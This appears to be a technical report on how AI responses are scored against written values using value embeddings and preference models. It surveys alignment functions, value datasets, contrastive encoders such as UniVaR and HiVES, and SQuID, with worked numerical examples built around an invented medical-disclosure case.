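# Scoring AI outputs against stated values with value embeddings and preference models

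## What is scored, and what counts as a stated value

Value scoring assigns a number to how closely an AI model's answers follow a written standard of conduct, such as "be honest" or "respect the user's choices". Developers can use these scores to choose between candidate answers or to train a model, and regulators or customers can use them to check developers' claims. The scores come from two kinds of tools, value embeddings and preference models. A value embedding places texts in a space of many dimensions so that texts expressing the same value lie close together. A preference model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Much of the difficulty is that both tools return a number for nearly any text, even when nobody has settled what the value means.

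In this report, values are human values, such as honesty or loyalty, that people treat as important and use to judge conduct. A value becomes a *stated value* when someone writes it down as a standard for a model, as a name, a definition, a rule or a set of examples. "Value" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by collecting numerical rewards. There, the value of a situation is the total reward the program can expect from that point on.

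### From the written value to the score

A language model receives a prompt, $x$, and produces a response, $y$. It usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can bring different responses on different occasions. Researchers therefore treat the model as a *policy*: a rule $\pi$ that gives every possible response a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. (The word has nothing to do with government or company policy here.) A *value score* $s_v(x,y)$ belongs to one response and one value $v$. A *policy score* belongs to the whole model, and is usually the average of the value scores over a set of prompts $D$ and over the responses that the policy gives to them:

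$$S_v(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,s_v(x,y)\,]$$

Scores depend on the prompts as well as the model. A model asked only about train times has little occasion to lie, so its average honesty score will be high even if it would lie in response to other prompts.

An *encoder* is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers of fixed length, the text's *embedding*. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $w$ is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

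$$\cos(u,w)=\frac{u\cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For $u=(1,0)$ and $w=(0.6,0.8)$ it is 0.6, and doubling the length of $w$ does not change it. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring and steering the values that language models express, first scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine is simply a sum of products.

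Someone first writes down a value, such as honesty, with or without a definition. An engineer then puts it in a form that a program can use: a vector in an embedding space, a model fitted to human comparisons, or the definition itself, pasted into the instructions of a *judge model* (a language model that rates responses in place of a person). The program uses that form to score a response. A developer can rank several responses to one prompt by score and take the best, or average scores over many prompts to audit the model.

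### An invented case

This report uses one invented example throughout. A user tells an AI model that their elderly parent's medical test has shown a worrying result, which the doctors have not yet confirmed, and asks whether to tell the parent. The developer has written down three values for the model: honesty, care and autonomy. Response A advises the user to tell the parent everything at once. Response B advises waiting, and answering gently if the parent asks. Response C advises asking the parent how much they want to know.

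The words honesty, autonomy and care do not determine the scores by themselves. All three responses are honest towards the user, so they tie if honesty means only that the model must not deceive the user. If honesty also covers the conduct that the model recommends, A scores higher than B. Autonomy could mean the user's freedom to decide or the parent's. B might score higher on care, or A might if the parent copes by preparing. People fill in these gaps without noticing, and a scoring program fills them in based on the texts and comparisons its developers trained it on.

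### Alignment functions and value systems

Researchers who study "value-aware" software agents have worked out a notation that keeps these questions apart. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a set of $m$ values, $V=\{v_1,\dots,v_m\}$, each of them at first no more than a label, and a set $E$ of items to judge. The items can be actions or outcomes; for a language model they are responses. A label acquires its meaning through an *alignment function*

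$$\mathcal{A}_{v_i}: E\to\mathbb{R},$$

which gives each item a number for how much it promotes or demotes the value. The numbers rank the items: $e'$ is at least as aligned with $v_i$ as $e$ exactly when $\mathcal{A}_{v_i}(e)\le\mathcal{A}_{v_i}(e')$. The vector of all these functions, $G_V=(\mathcal{A}_{v_1},\dots,\mathcal{A}_{v_m})$, is the *grounding function*.

Agents who share a grounding can still differ over what matters most. The *value system* of an agent $j$ is a ranking of all the items, ties allowed, and a *value system function* represents that ranking by combining the separate alignments. The general definition permits any rule of combination. For their learning method Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues restrict themselves to a weighted sum,

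$$\mathcal{A}_{j}(e)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i^{\,j}\,\mathcal{A}_{v_i}(e),$$

in which no weight is negative, so no agent in the model wants to see a value demoted. A companion paper, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, adds the convention that the weights sum to 1.

Their worked example has two car routes and two values, efficiency and sustainability. The route through the city centre is quicker but wastes fuel in traffic. Its alignments are −1.8 for efficiency (travel time, counted negatively) and −2.0 for sustainability (fuel), while the motorway's are −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability to a driver, the city route scores $2(-1.8)-2.0=-5.6$ and the motorway scores $2(-2.1)-1.2=-5.4$. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though the city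 route scores better on efficiency. With weights that sum to 1, the city route scores higher overall only when efficiency has more than 8/11 of the weight, about 73 per cent.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result in this example depends on the units. If someone converts the travel times from hours to minutes but leaves the weights alone, the city route scores −218 and the motorway −253.2. This reverses the preference, though the roads and the driver's priorities are the same. Hours can at least be converted to minutes, but scores for honesty and care have no common unit, so an instruction to weigh honesty "twice as much" has no definite meaning until someone has fixed both scales.

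Two assumptions in this framework matter when applying it to language models. First, it is consequentialist, as the researchers point out. It gives items degrees of alignment and forbids none outright, so it is poorly suited to absolute prohibitions. Second, it assumes that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in the weights they give the values, with medical ethics as the favourable example. The companion paper provides a way to test the second assumption. The *discordance* of two rankings is the share of pairs of items that they order differently, and the *coherence* of a proposed shared meaning is 1 minus its average discordance with the rankings of individual people. Suppose two people who would both say they understand the word "honest" rank responses A, B and C by honesty. If they agree that A is the most honest but disagree about the order of B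 and C, they order one of the three pairs differently, so their discordance is one third.

### Relevance, direction and intensity

An alignment function combines several judgements into one number. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) separates two of them. Its model, Kaleido, first predicts whether a value is *relevant* to a situation, then predicts its *valence*, meaning whether it supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on context. If the action is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, honesty is relevant and opposes it, the friend's well-being is relevant and supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. GPT-4 generated the training data, which consists of 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 everyday situations. In a check of a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved 91 per cent of the entries and 87 per cent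 of the valence labels.

*Intensity* is how strongly a response expresses a value, which neither relevance nor direction captures. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier scoring methods, which relied on word lists or coarse ratings, for detecting whether a value is present but not how strongly it is expressed. They define intensity as a function $I(y\mid x,a)$ of the response $y$, the prompt $x$ and the value $a$, on a scale from −10 to 10. They call a model steerable when a request to express value $a$ at strength $\lambda$ produces a response with $I(y\mid x,a)\approx\lambda$.

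In one defensible set of direction labels for the invented case, honesty covers what the model recommends, and care and autonomy apply to the parent.

| | A: tell everything at once | B: wait, answer gently if asked | C: ask how much they want to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | supports | depends | supports |
| Care | opposes | supports | supports |
| Autonomy | depends | opposes | supports |

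The table doesn't show degree, and only for that reason does Response C look like the easy winner. A and C have the same label for honesty, although A tells the parent all of the news and C lets the parent decline to hear it. A developer who values honesty far more than the other values might still prefer A, but would need intensities to see why. Scoring the cells marked "depends" would lose different information. On a scale from −10 to 10, they would probably score near zero, as would an irrelevant value, so a reader could not tell from the score whether a value counts both for and against a response or is irrelevant to it.

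*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) defines a value as a function that takes a described situation and two possible actions and returns one of the actions. The definition follows the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who described values as standards that guide action and are most visible when challenged. A *conflict scenario* is a situation in which two values return different actions. Under the reading in the table, the choice between A and B is a conflict scenario for honesty and care. This basic definition has no degrees. It suits tests in which a model must choose, but it doesn't measure how much was at stake in the choice.

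### Where stated values come from

The oldest source of value labels is academic theory. Kim and colleagues draw on four lists: Schwartz's basic values, moral foundations theory, the duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross, and catalogues of human rights. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism) and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one act can easily serve both. Benevolence and universalism, for example, both involve caring about more than oneself. Values on opposite sides conflict, so pursuing power tends to work against universalism, and self-direction is hard to combine with conformity. Scorers can use the circle as a check, because a method that repeatedly gives the same texts high scores for both power and universalism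 is probably flawed.

Ten labels can be too few to show a conflict between values. Schwartz puts honesty under benevolence, next to helpfulness, so in the invented case honesty and care share a label and the labels don't show the conflict between A and B. Moral foundations theory lists moral intuitions such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, but has no separate one for honesty. Ross counted truthfulness under the duty of fidelity. The Kaleido data are much more detailed, with about 4,200 distinct values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties, many of them close variants of one another. Kim and colleagues' own plain-language inventory falls in between, with 142 values, 158 duties and 107 rights.

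What a score should measure also depends on whether a label names a value, a duty or a right. Sorensen and colleagues define values as goods or ideals that people pursue, duties as obligations that apply whether or not a person wants to meet them, and rights as claims that a person has against others. If honesty is treated as a value, B has somewhat less of it than A. If it is treated as a duty not to lie, B does not violate it as long as the user tells the truth when the parent asks. If the parent has a right to know their own test results, B infringes that right from the first day of waiting.

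Developers' own documents are a more direct source. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, and Liu and colleagues turned it into a list of values for use in experiments. They began with 211 tenets that Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had extracted from the document. A language model checked whether each tenet describes one coherent trait of behaviour, whether a reader could recognise the trait in a single exchange, and whether an ordinary model could produce the opposite behaviour without refusing. Only 106 tenets passed all three checks. The researchers then removed four as too specific to Claude or Anthropic and three for which they could hardly generate opposing examples, and merged overlapping entries among the remaining 99 until they had 66. A language model then condensed each entry into a phrase, with a target of 10 to 25 words.

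This filtering limits what the list can measure. It removes behaviour that appears only over a long conversation or through tool use, and prohibitions whose opposite a normal model refuses to write, such as those on helping with biological weapons. It also removes what the filter's instructions call meta-traits, and they give the proportional weighing of priorities as an example. In the notation above, the list keeps material for the alignment functions and discards guidance on the weights. A high score on all 66 values would therefore not show whether a model balances them as the constitution asks.

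The surviving definitions are far more precise than one-word labels, but they still fit the invented case poorly. Those on honesty mostly concern the model's own statements, such as whether it gives honest feedback on creative work, acknowledges uncertainty, and is open about information it withholds. Those on autonomy protect the user's choices, and one of them covers only risky choices that mainly affect the user. The definition that applies most directly to the parent requires the model to be "honest and considerate toward third parties", but honesty and consideration conflict in A and B.

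A list of values can also come from observing a model. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) looked for the normative considerations that Claude 3 and 3.5 models stated or showed in real conversations with users, and found 3,307 values. That list is too long to work with, so researchers merge its entries, and the number of values depends on how far they merge. Liu and colleagues use a level of the study's own hierarchy that has 266 values, while Anthropic clustered the same 3,307 by hand in a July 2026 follow-up and got 339. The follow-up also sampled 309,815 conversations and placed them along axes such as warmth against rigour. The more Claude expresses values at one end of an axis, the less it tends to express those at the other, although a single conversation can contain both. These axes resemble Schwartz's oppositions, but they are based on how often one model expresses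 certain values and could look different for another model. Observed values also don't set a standard, since even a model that flatters its users has a pattern of values. Someone must still decide which of the observed values the model ought to have.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, set the standard first, by asking people directly. A language model interviews participants about a hard request to a chatbot and condenses each person's answer into a *values card*. The card consists mainly of *attentional policies*, the things a person pays attention to when making that kind of choice. The talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* uses honesty as an example. One speaker watches for words that listeners might take in a stronger sense than intended, while another tries to justify statements with rigorous methods.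 Both call this honesty, but they get different cards because a card's attentional policies matter much more than its title. The cards then enter a *moral graph*, a collection of triples. Each triple contains a context and two cards, the second of which participants judge to be wiser in that context.

The cards are useful for scoring because a judge model can answer a question like "Does the response attend to how much the parent wants to know?" about C with some confidence, which is not true of "Is the response caring?" However, one card ranks above another only within a context. Someone has to decide which context a new prompt belongs to before anything can be scored, and a prompt that combines illness, family and uncertain evidence may belong to several.

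### Undefined values, and the cost of defining them

Much of the research on value alignment does not define values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024, using a fixed list of questions. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 90 per cent treated values as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent of the papers, and 91 per cent named no particular group whose values the model should follow. They judged that 66 per cent described values in a "thin" way, only as quantities for calculation, and 3 per cent in a "thick" way, tied to the life of a society.

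Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The paper reports overall agreement between readers of around 85 per cent, but the fifteen questions in its agreement table average about 70 per cent. On a scale where 0 means that two readers agree half the time and 1 means that they always agree, the readers reached 0.50 on whether a paper defines value and only 0.06 on thin against thick. The finding that most of these papers leave values undefined is therefore reasonably secure, but the split between thin and thick is close to guesswork. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cite four well-known works on learning from human preferences or feedback, so preferences were likely to feature heavily in the sample. Leaving value undefined is still a problem, because a method that measures an undefined quantity measures whatever its data happen to contain.

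Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that the two common formats for values, preference records and plain text, both have this defect. A record of preferences mixes values with impulse, habit and social pressure, and it leaves out people's reasons, so someone who puts career before family out of ambition looks the same as someone who does it under pressure from others. Plain text carries meaning but doesn't settle how a principle applies. In their example, a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student wants the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of each, so "helpful" is compatible with all three. They call for "thick models of value", which would restrict what may count as a value and record how values support or improve on one another. For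 instance, when honesty and tact conflict, a more comprehensive value such as respect for the other person might explain when each should give way. Values cards are one of their few working examples, and they concede that the approach is "still mostly theoretical".

The argument against bare text is convincing, and the invented case supports it, but detailed definitions give a scorer much more to process. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system for a related task, labelling harmful conversations. The system gives each category of harm its own rulebook, in which every rule is meant to settle a borderline case. The harassment rulebook runs to more than 300 lines, and the language model reads all of it for every conversation it labels. At that length, rulebooks for the 66 constitutional values would add up to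 nearly 20,000 lines for each response scored. They would also be too long for the encoder that Liu and colleagues use to embed their short definitions, all-mpnet-base-v2, which by default cuts off text after 384 word pieces and so would ignore most of a 300-line definition. Detailed definitions therefore suit judge models better than embeddings. A judge model can read a whole rulebook, though it has to process every line each time. Embeddings take little compute to compare once they are made, but they work best with definitions of a sentence or two.

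## How a text encoder is trained to represent values

General-purpose encoders tend to place texts close together when they share a subject or wording. They will usually place "Doctors should be honest with patients" closer to "Doctors should reassure patients" than to "Accountants should report the real figures." A value embedding should reverse this, placing the two sentences about honesty closer together. Researchers can use contrastive training to do this, further training an existing encoder on pairs of texts that should be close.

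### Contrastive training

Someone first has to decide which texts count as alike. For a value embedding, the texts about the honest doctor and the honest accountant could form a *positive pair*, with every other text in the same training batch serving as a *negative*. The encoder turns all the texts into vectors. A formula, the *loss*, gives a low number if each text's vector is closer to its partner's than to those of the negatives. The training program changes the encoder's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many batches. Because the process doesn't use a definition of honesty, the encoder learns whatever distinguishes the partners from the negatives, which may or may not be honesty.

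A widely used loss is InfoNCE. For a text with embedding $z_i$ and a batch of $B$ candidate partners $z_1^+,\dots,z_B^+$, of which $z_i^+$ is the right one, it is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j^+)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity such as the cosine, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the *temperature*. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works like a probability that the encoder picks the right partner. The loss for the batch is the average of the $\ell_i$.

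In an example with invented numbers, the honest doctor text has a similarity of 0.4 to the honest accountant (the right partner), 0.6 to the reassuring doctor and 0.1 to a sentence about train times. Dividing by the temperature, $\tau=0.1$, gives 4, 6 and 1, whose exponentials are 54.6, 403.4 and 2.7. The right partner's share is $54.6/460.7\approx0.12$, so the loss is $-\log 0.12\approx2.13$. Equal shares for all three would give a loss of $\log 3\approx1.10$, so the encoder is doing worse than chance. If training swaps the two higher similarities, the right partner's share rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

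A low temperature concentrates training on near misses. The gradient of the loss pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the sum. Before the swap, at $\tau=0.1$, the reassuring-doctor text has a share of 0.88 and the train-times text has a share of 0.006, so training pushes the doctor text away about 150 times as strongly. At $\tau=1$ the shares are 0.41 and 0.25, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. Concentrating on near misses is useful if they express a different value, but if someone has mislabelled one, training pushes hardest against a text that should be close.

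### UniVaR: pairing answers by their source

In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this method to build UniVaR (Universal Value Representation), an embedding meant to capture a language model's values but not its wording, syntax or style. They assumed that a model answering in a given language has one set of values, so any two samples of its answers to value-laden questions should share them. This let them train the encoder without labelling the values in the texts.

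The researchers began with 87 reference values from sources such as the World Values Survey and Schwartz's theory. Language models wrote 50 questions for each value, for example whether it is better to share the credit for a success or to take it all. The researchers removed irrelevant questions by hand, leaving 4,296. Adding four paraphrases of each brought the total to 21,480, which a translation program translated into 25 languages. Fifteen language models answered the questions in the languages they support, and the program translated the non-English answers into English. This produced about a million question–answer pairs. The researchers trained the encoder on answers from eight of the models and used the other seven only for testing.

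A positive pair in UniVaR consists of two *views*, which are sets of question–answer pairs from the same model in the same language. For example, one view might contain five Chinese answers from ChatGLM-3, one of the eight training models, and the other might contain several different Chinese answers from it. The negatives come from other combinations of model and language. ChatGLM-3 in English and ChatGLM-3 in Chinese count as different sources because earlier studies found that models express different values in different languages.

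The mathematical justification uses *mutual information*, $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ideally the embedding $Z$ would maximise

$$I(\vartheta_{\text{value}};Z)-H(Z)$$

where $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$ stands for whatever in the model determines its values, and $H(Z)$, the entropy, is the total information in the embedding. The first term favours information about values and the second penalises anything extra. Nobody can observe $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$ directly, so Cahyawijaya and colleagues maximise $I(Z_{X_1};Z_{X_2})$ instead, the information that the embeddings of the two views share. InfoNCE does this indirectly, since the shared information is at least $\log B$ minus the loss. With UniVaR's batches of 64, a loss of 1 guarantees at least $\log 64-1\approx3.16$ units.

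This replacement is sound only if the two views share only values. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder also keeps any irrelevant information the views share. Paraphrase and translation remove some of it, but both views still come from the same model, and its phrasing can be as constant as its values.

To test the result, the researchers took new questions from three value surveys and from ValuePrism, the dataset behind the Kaleido model. They checked whether the source of a question–answer pair can be identified from its embedding alone, choosing among 127 classes. Each class is a combination of model and language, not a value. One version of the test, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), assigns each embedding to the most common class among the 50 closest labelled ones. The other, a *linear probe*, trains a simple classifier on the embeddings while leaving the encoder unchanged.

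| Encoder | k-NN accuracy | Linear probe, first guess | Linear probe, ten guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniVaR, views of up to 5 answers | 20.37% | 18.67% | 61.70% |
| LaBSE, best ordinary sentence encoder | 4.03% | 11.76% | 47.48% |
| Nomic Embed, UniVaR's starting point | 1.03% | 7.11% | 33.29% |
| Random guessing | 0.78% | 0.78% | 7.8% |

UniVaR's lead is large with k-NN and much smaller with the linear probe. Ordinary embeddings evidently already hold much of the information about an answer's source, and UniVaR's training makes more of it show up in the distances between embeddings. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers trained UniVaR, but not the ordinary encoders, to group answers by model and language, which is the task they tested.

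Style could account for much of the accuracy. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a text-embedding model to identify which of five chat models had written a response to a general prompt, rather than a question about values. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. Accuracy barely fell when they shuffled the words, and it stayed above 90 per cent after another model had rephrased or translated the responses. The study did not examine UniVaR, and five classes are far easier to separate than 127, but it suggests that translation does little to stop a model from relying on style.

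Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they gave the encoder answers to questions that have little to do with values, such as a request for a Python implementation of a search algorithm. Identification became much less accurate, as one would expect if the embedding represents values. However, UniVaR was trained only on value-laden questions, so it might instead have learned how each model writes about moral matters, which would not help it recognise the same model's code. In the second check, the encoder had to identify the original language of European Parliament speeches that had been translated into English. UniVaR was right 8.4 per cent of the time, while the other encoders scored between 12 and 18 per cent. In a question-and-answer format closer to its training data, UniVaR's accuracy roughly doubled to 17.1 per cent, still below every sentence encoder tested.

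The maps of the embedding also fit both interpretations. Answers in the same language cluster together even when they come from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean lie near one another, as do Indonesian, Malay and Arabic. Linguistic kinship doesn't easily explain the second group, since Arabic is unrelated to Indonesian and Malay. English lies apart from French and German, and the researchers point out that English-speaking countries also form their own group on the World Values Survey's cultural map. But the English answers were the only ones not put through the translation program, and that difference could also produce the gap.

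One of their examples shows how hard the two are to separate by reading. Asked in English whether to take an experimental vaccine, ChatGPT declines to give personal medical advice and refers the user to a professional, but it recommends vaccination when asked in Chinese. The researchers interpret this as a contrast between freedom of choice and social responsibility. But the English answer could just as well be a stock disclaimer that OpenAI trained into the model, which would identify ChatGPT without revealing much about its values.

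Another experiment gives somewhat better evidence about values. The researchers trained Phi-2, a small model, to prefer answers that two other models had given in Chinese over their answers in English. During training, the average embedding of Phi-2's answers moved towards the Chinese region of the map, and some of the views it expressed changed too. When asked how important it is that friends and family can rely on you completely, Phi-2 first replied that it was not very important, but after 1,000 training steps it replied that it was very important. The preferred answers differed in style as well as content, so distance on the map still reflects both. A cleaner test would have one model write from several sets of values and several models write from the same set, then check whether the embeddings group by values or by model.

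Even if UniVaR measured values perfectly, it would not by itself give a score for honesty. It can place one model's answers nearer to another's, but its training does not identify which direction in the space represents honesty. Someone has to label texts by value to identify that direction.

### HiVES: labels arranged in a hierarchy

Kim and colleagues trained HiVES, the embedding component of VALUEFLOW, on labelled texts from six existing datasets. The texts cover VALUEFLOW's four theories of values, duties and rights, each arranged as a tree. In Schwartz's tree, for example, self-transcendence branches into benevolence, universalism and humility, and benevolence branches into caring and dependability. Ross's seven duties form a single level. A text's label consists of its path through the tree and a direction, either for or against.

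A panel of seven language models does most of the labelling. Five have openly available weights, and the other two are GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. At each branching point in the tree of values, every model votes for one branch. A branch wins if at least five models choose it or if it leads by at least two votes. Otherwise the panel votes again with "neutral" as an extra option. If neutral wins a majority, the text goes no further down the tree. Human annotators settle the remaining cases. To label whether the text supports or opposes the value, each model votes +1 (supports), 0 (unrelated) or −1 (opposes), and the median vote sets the label. If the votes are widely scattered, the panel tries again with the broader parent value, and the researchers drop the text if that fails too.

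These rules do not require a majority. With five or more branches to choose from, the votes could split 3–1–1–1–1, and the branch with three of the seven votes would win. The annotators are not fully independent of the panel, because they see its votes and are instructed to treat them as evidence. The labels in HiVES are therefore largely the opinions of language models. Using seven models from different companies reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but not the effect of misreadings the models share.

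The first training stage works within each theory. Kim and colleagues use a version of the contrastive loss that allows a text several partners. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of texts $i$ and $j$ divided by the temperature, and $P_v(i)$ the texts in the batch that share both the first $v$ levels of $i$'s path and its direction. At level $v$, the loss for text $i$ is an average over these partners:

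$$\ell_i^{(v)}=-\frac{1}{|P_v(i)|}\sum_{j\in P_v(i)}\log p_{ij},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is partner $j$'s share of the sum, as in InfoNCE. The hierarchical loss $L_{\text{hier}}$ averages the losses over the texts in the batch, and then over the levels. Suppose one text approves of keeping a promise to a friend (dependability) and another approves of nursing a sick friend (caring). They are partners at the first two levels, since both support benevolence, but not at the third. Two texts in favour of keeping promises are partners at all three levels, so the loss pulls them together more strongly. A text that approves of breaking promises is not a partner of either of them at any level, even though it concerns the same value, so the encoder also learns whether a text supports or opposes a value.

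Stage one does not connect the theories. For example, Ross's duty of fidelity and Schwartz's dependability overlap in meaning, but no training pair links them. Kim and colleagues therefore built a set of shared points, or *anchors*. They embedded all the texts with a larger general-purpose encoder, grouped the vectors into about 500 clusters, and had GPT-4.1 summarise the most central examples of each cluster in one neutral sentence. After they removed clusters with little support and merged near-duplicates, 274 anchors remained. One of them, "Telling a lie to protect someone's emotions", resembles the invented case.

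The anchors may reflect subject matter more than values, because a general-purpose encoder grouped the texts. One anchor is about sacrificing someone to save others. Its cluster includes a text about a person who would give up their own life to rescue children from a burning church, and another about someone who sacrifices teammates to win a game. Both texts are about sacrifice, but few people would say they express the same value.

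The second stage pulls each text towards its assigned anchors and away from the rest:

$$L=L_{\text{hier}}+0.5\,L_{\text{anchor}}+1.0\,L_{\text{theory}}$$

The two new terms are InfoNCE losses, the first for individual anchors and the second for anchors at the level of a theory. Keeping $L_{\text{hier}}$ in the sum helps the encoder retain what it learned in stage one. The temperature is 0.10 for the hierarchical term and 0.07 for the two anchor terms, so in all three the wrong matches most similar to the correct one influence training most. Stage one takes 450,000 steps and stage two takes 50,000.

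Kim and colleagues compared HiVES with UniVaR and with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the encoder they started from. *Ranking accuracy* measures how often texts with closer labels have more similar embeddings. *Similarity correlation* measures how closely the similarity of two texts' embeddings follows a target number, which is the number of levels the texts share plus 0.5 if their directions match. HiVES improved on both encoders by over 20 per cent in ranking accuracy and over 50 per cent in similarity correlation, though the wording does not make clear whether these are relative gains or percentage points. Both measures depend on the panel's labels being correct, and their description does not mention a separate test set. HiVES also had an advantage because it alone was trained on those labels. The gains show that training can fit an encoder to a hierarchy of values, but they are weak evidence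 that the encoder agrees with human readers.

Both measures also give direction too little weight for scoring responses. The texts in favour of keeping promises and breaking them share three levels but differ in direction, so their target is 3. The texts in favour of keeping promises and nursing a friend share two levels and the direction, so their target is 2.5. By this standard, a good embedding places the text for keeping promises closer to the one for breaking them than to the one for nursing a friend, and ranking accuracy uses the same order. The training loss rewards the opposite order, which is the right one for scoring responses because a dependability score is useless if support and opposition look alike. The reported gains are therefore little evidence of whether HiVES can distinguish support from opposition.

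### SQuID: recovering the structure without retraining

Ordinary embeddings may already contain more information about values than their raw similarities suggest. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, using the 57-statement questionnaire of Schwartz and his co-workers. The questionnaire covers 19 narrowly defined values, with three statements for each. Each statement describes a person who considers something important, such as forming independent views or having a good time. When people rate how much they resemble each description, their ratings for opposed values tend to correlate negatively.

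The raw embeddings do not reproduce those negative correlations. All 57 statements are short English descriptions of what matters to somebody, and nearly all have the same grammatical form. These similarities add a large shared component to every vector, which outweighs the differences. Suppose two opposed statements have the embeddings $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, where the first coordinate represents what all the statements share and the second represents the value. Their cosine is $(9-1)/10=0.8$, so they look very similar.

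SQuID (Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials) subtracts the average of all the statements from each one:

$$\tilde y_i=y_i-\bar y,\qquad \bar y=\frac{1}{57}\sum_{k=1}^{57}y_k$$

If the average in the example is $(3,0)$, the two vectors become $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and their cosine falls from 0.8 to −1. Pellert and colleagues then average the three statements for each value and correlate the 19 resulting vectors. The method needs no labels or training, and embedding all 57 statements with every model took less than 20 minutes on an ordinary 2018 laptop.

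Negative correlations alone would prove little, because the subtraction produces them automatically. Once the vectors add up to zero, the average dot product of two different vectors has to be negative, whatever the texts are about. The researchers therefore used ratings by people in 49 countries to check whether the right values came out opposed. Across the 171 possible pairs of values, the correlations from the embeddings and those from the ratings agreed with $r=0.74$, so a straight line explains 55 per cent of the variation.

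Pellert and colleagues also drew both sets of correlations as two-dimensional maps, with similar values close together, and rotated one map to fit the other. The values formed a circle like Schwartz's in the embedding map. The agreement between the maps was 0.88 on one axis, which is within the range conventionally called "fair" (0.85 to 0.94), and 0.82 on the other, just below it. Statements about the same value were also about as consistent with one another as in the human data, averaging 0.77 on a standard measure of internal consistency, compared with 0.70 for people.

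These figures come from the best of five encoders, Linq-Embed-Mistral. The others matched the human map less well, and one that other researchers had fine-tuned on personality questionnaires reached only 0.53 and 0.26. A user with a new set of values and no human ratings would not know whether the encoder they chose was a good one. Pellert and colleagues note that the questionnaire is public, so it and the theory behind it may be in the encoders' training data, but they doubt that this matters much.

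The result is encouraging for scoring because it suggests that ordinary embeddings contain the difference between power and universalism, and that subtracting the average can expose it. But psychologists wrote each of these statements to express one value positively, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot's advice, which can express several values or oppose them. The subtraction also depends on which statements are in the collection. If a developer adds twenty about care, the average moves towards care and every similarity changes, even between statements unrelated to care.

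### From a stated value to a value vector

A developer who has written "honesty" into a standard can turn it into a vector in two ways. The simpler is to embed the definition and measure the cosine between it and each response. The other uses examples. HiVES averages the embeddings of texts that support the value and scales the result to length one, giving $c_v^+$. It does the same for texts that oppose the value, giving $c_v^-$, and takes the difference:

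$$\mathbf v=\frac{c_v^+-c_v^-}{\lVert c_v^+-c_v^-\rVert}$$

As in SQuID, the subtraction largely cancels out anything that the supporting and opposing texts have in common, such as their subject. The score of a response with embedding $e$, also scaled to length one, is $e\cdot\mathbf v$. Because both averages have length one, the score is positive exactly when the response is closer to the supporting examples than to the opposing ones.

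The invented case shows how using both sets of examples differs from using only one. Suppose the first coordinate measures how much a text is about family illness, and the second how much it favours honesty. The honest examples average $(0.8,0.6)$ and the dishonest ones $(0.8,-0.6)$, so the honesty vector is $(0,1)$. Response A (tell the parent everything at once) has the embedding $(0.6,0.8)$, Response B (wait, and answer gently if asked) has $(0.96,-0.28)$, and Response C (ask how much the parent wants to know) has $(0.96,0.28)$.

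| | Similarity to the honest examples alone | Score along the honesty vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.28 |

A and C score almost the same when compared with the honest examples alone, and B looks moderately honest because it is also about a sick relative. Their scores along the honesty vector are far apart, and B's is on the dishonest side. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, none of which has a label such as "honesty", but the calculation is the same.

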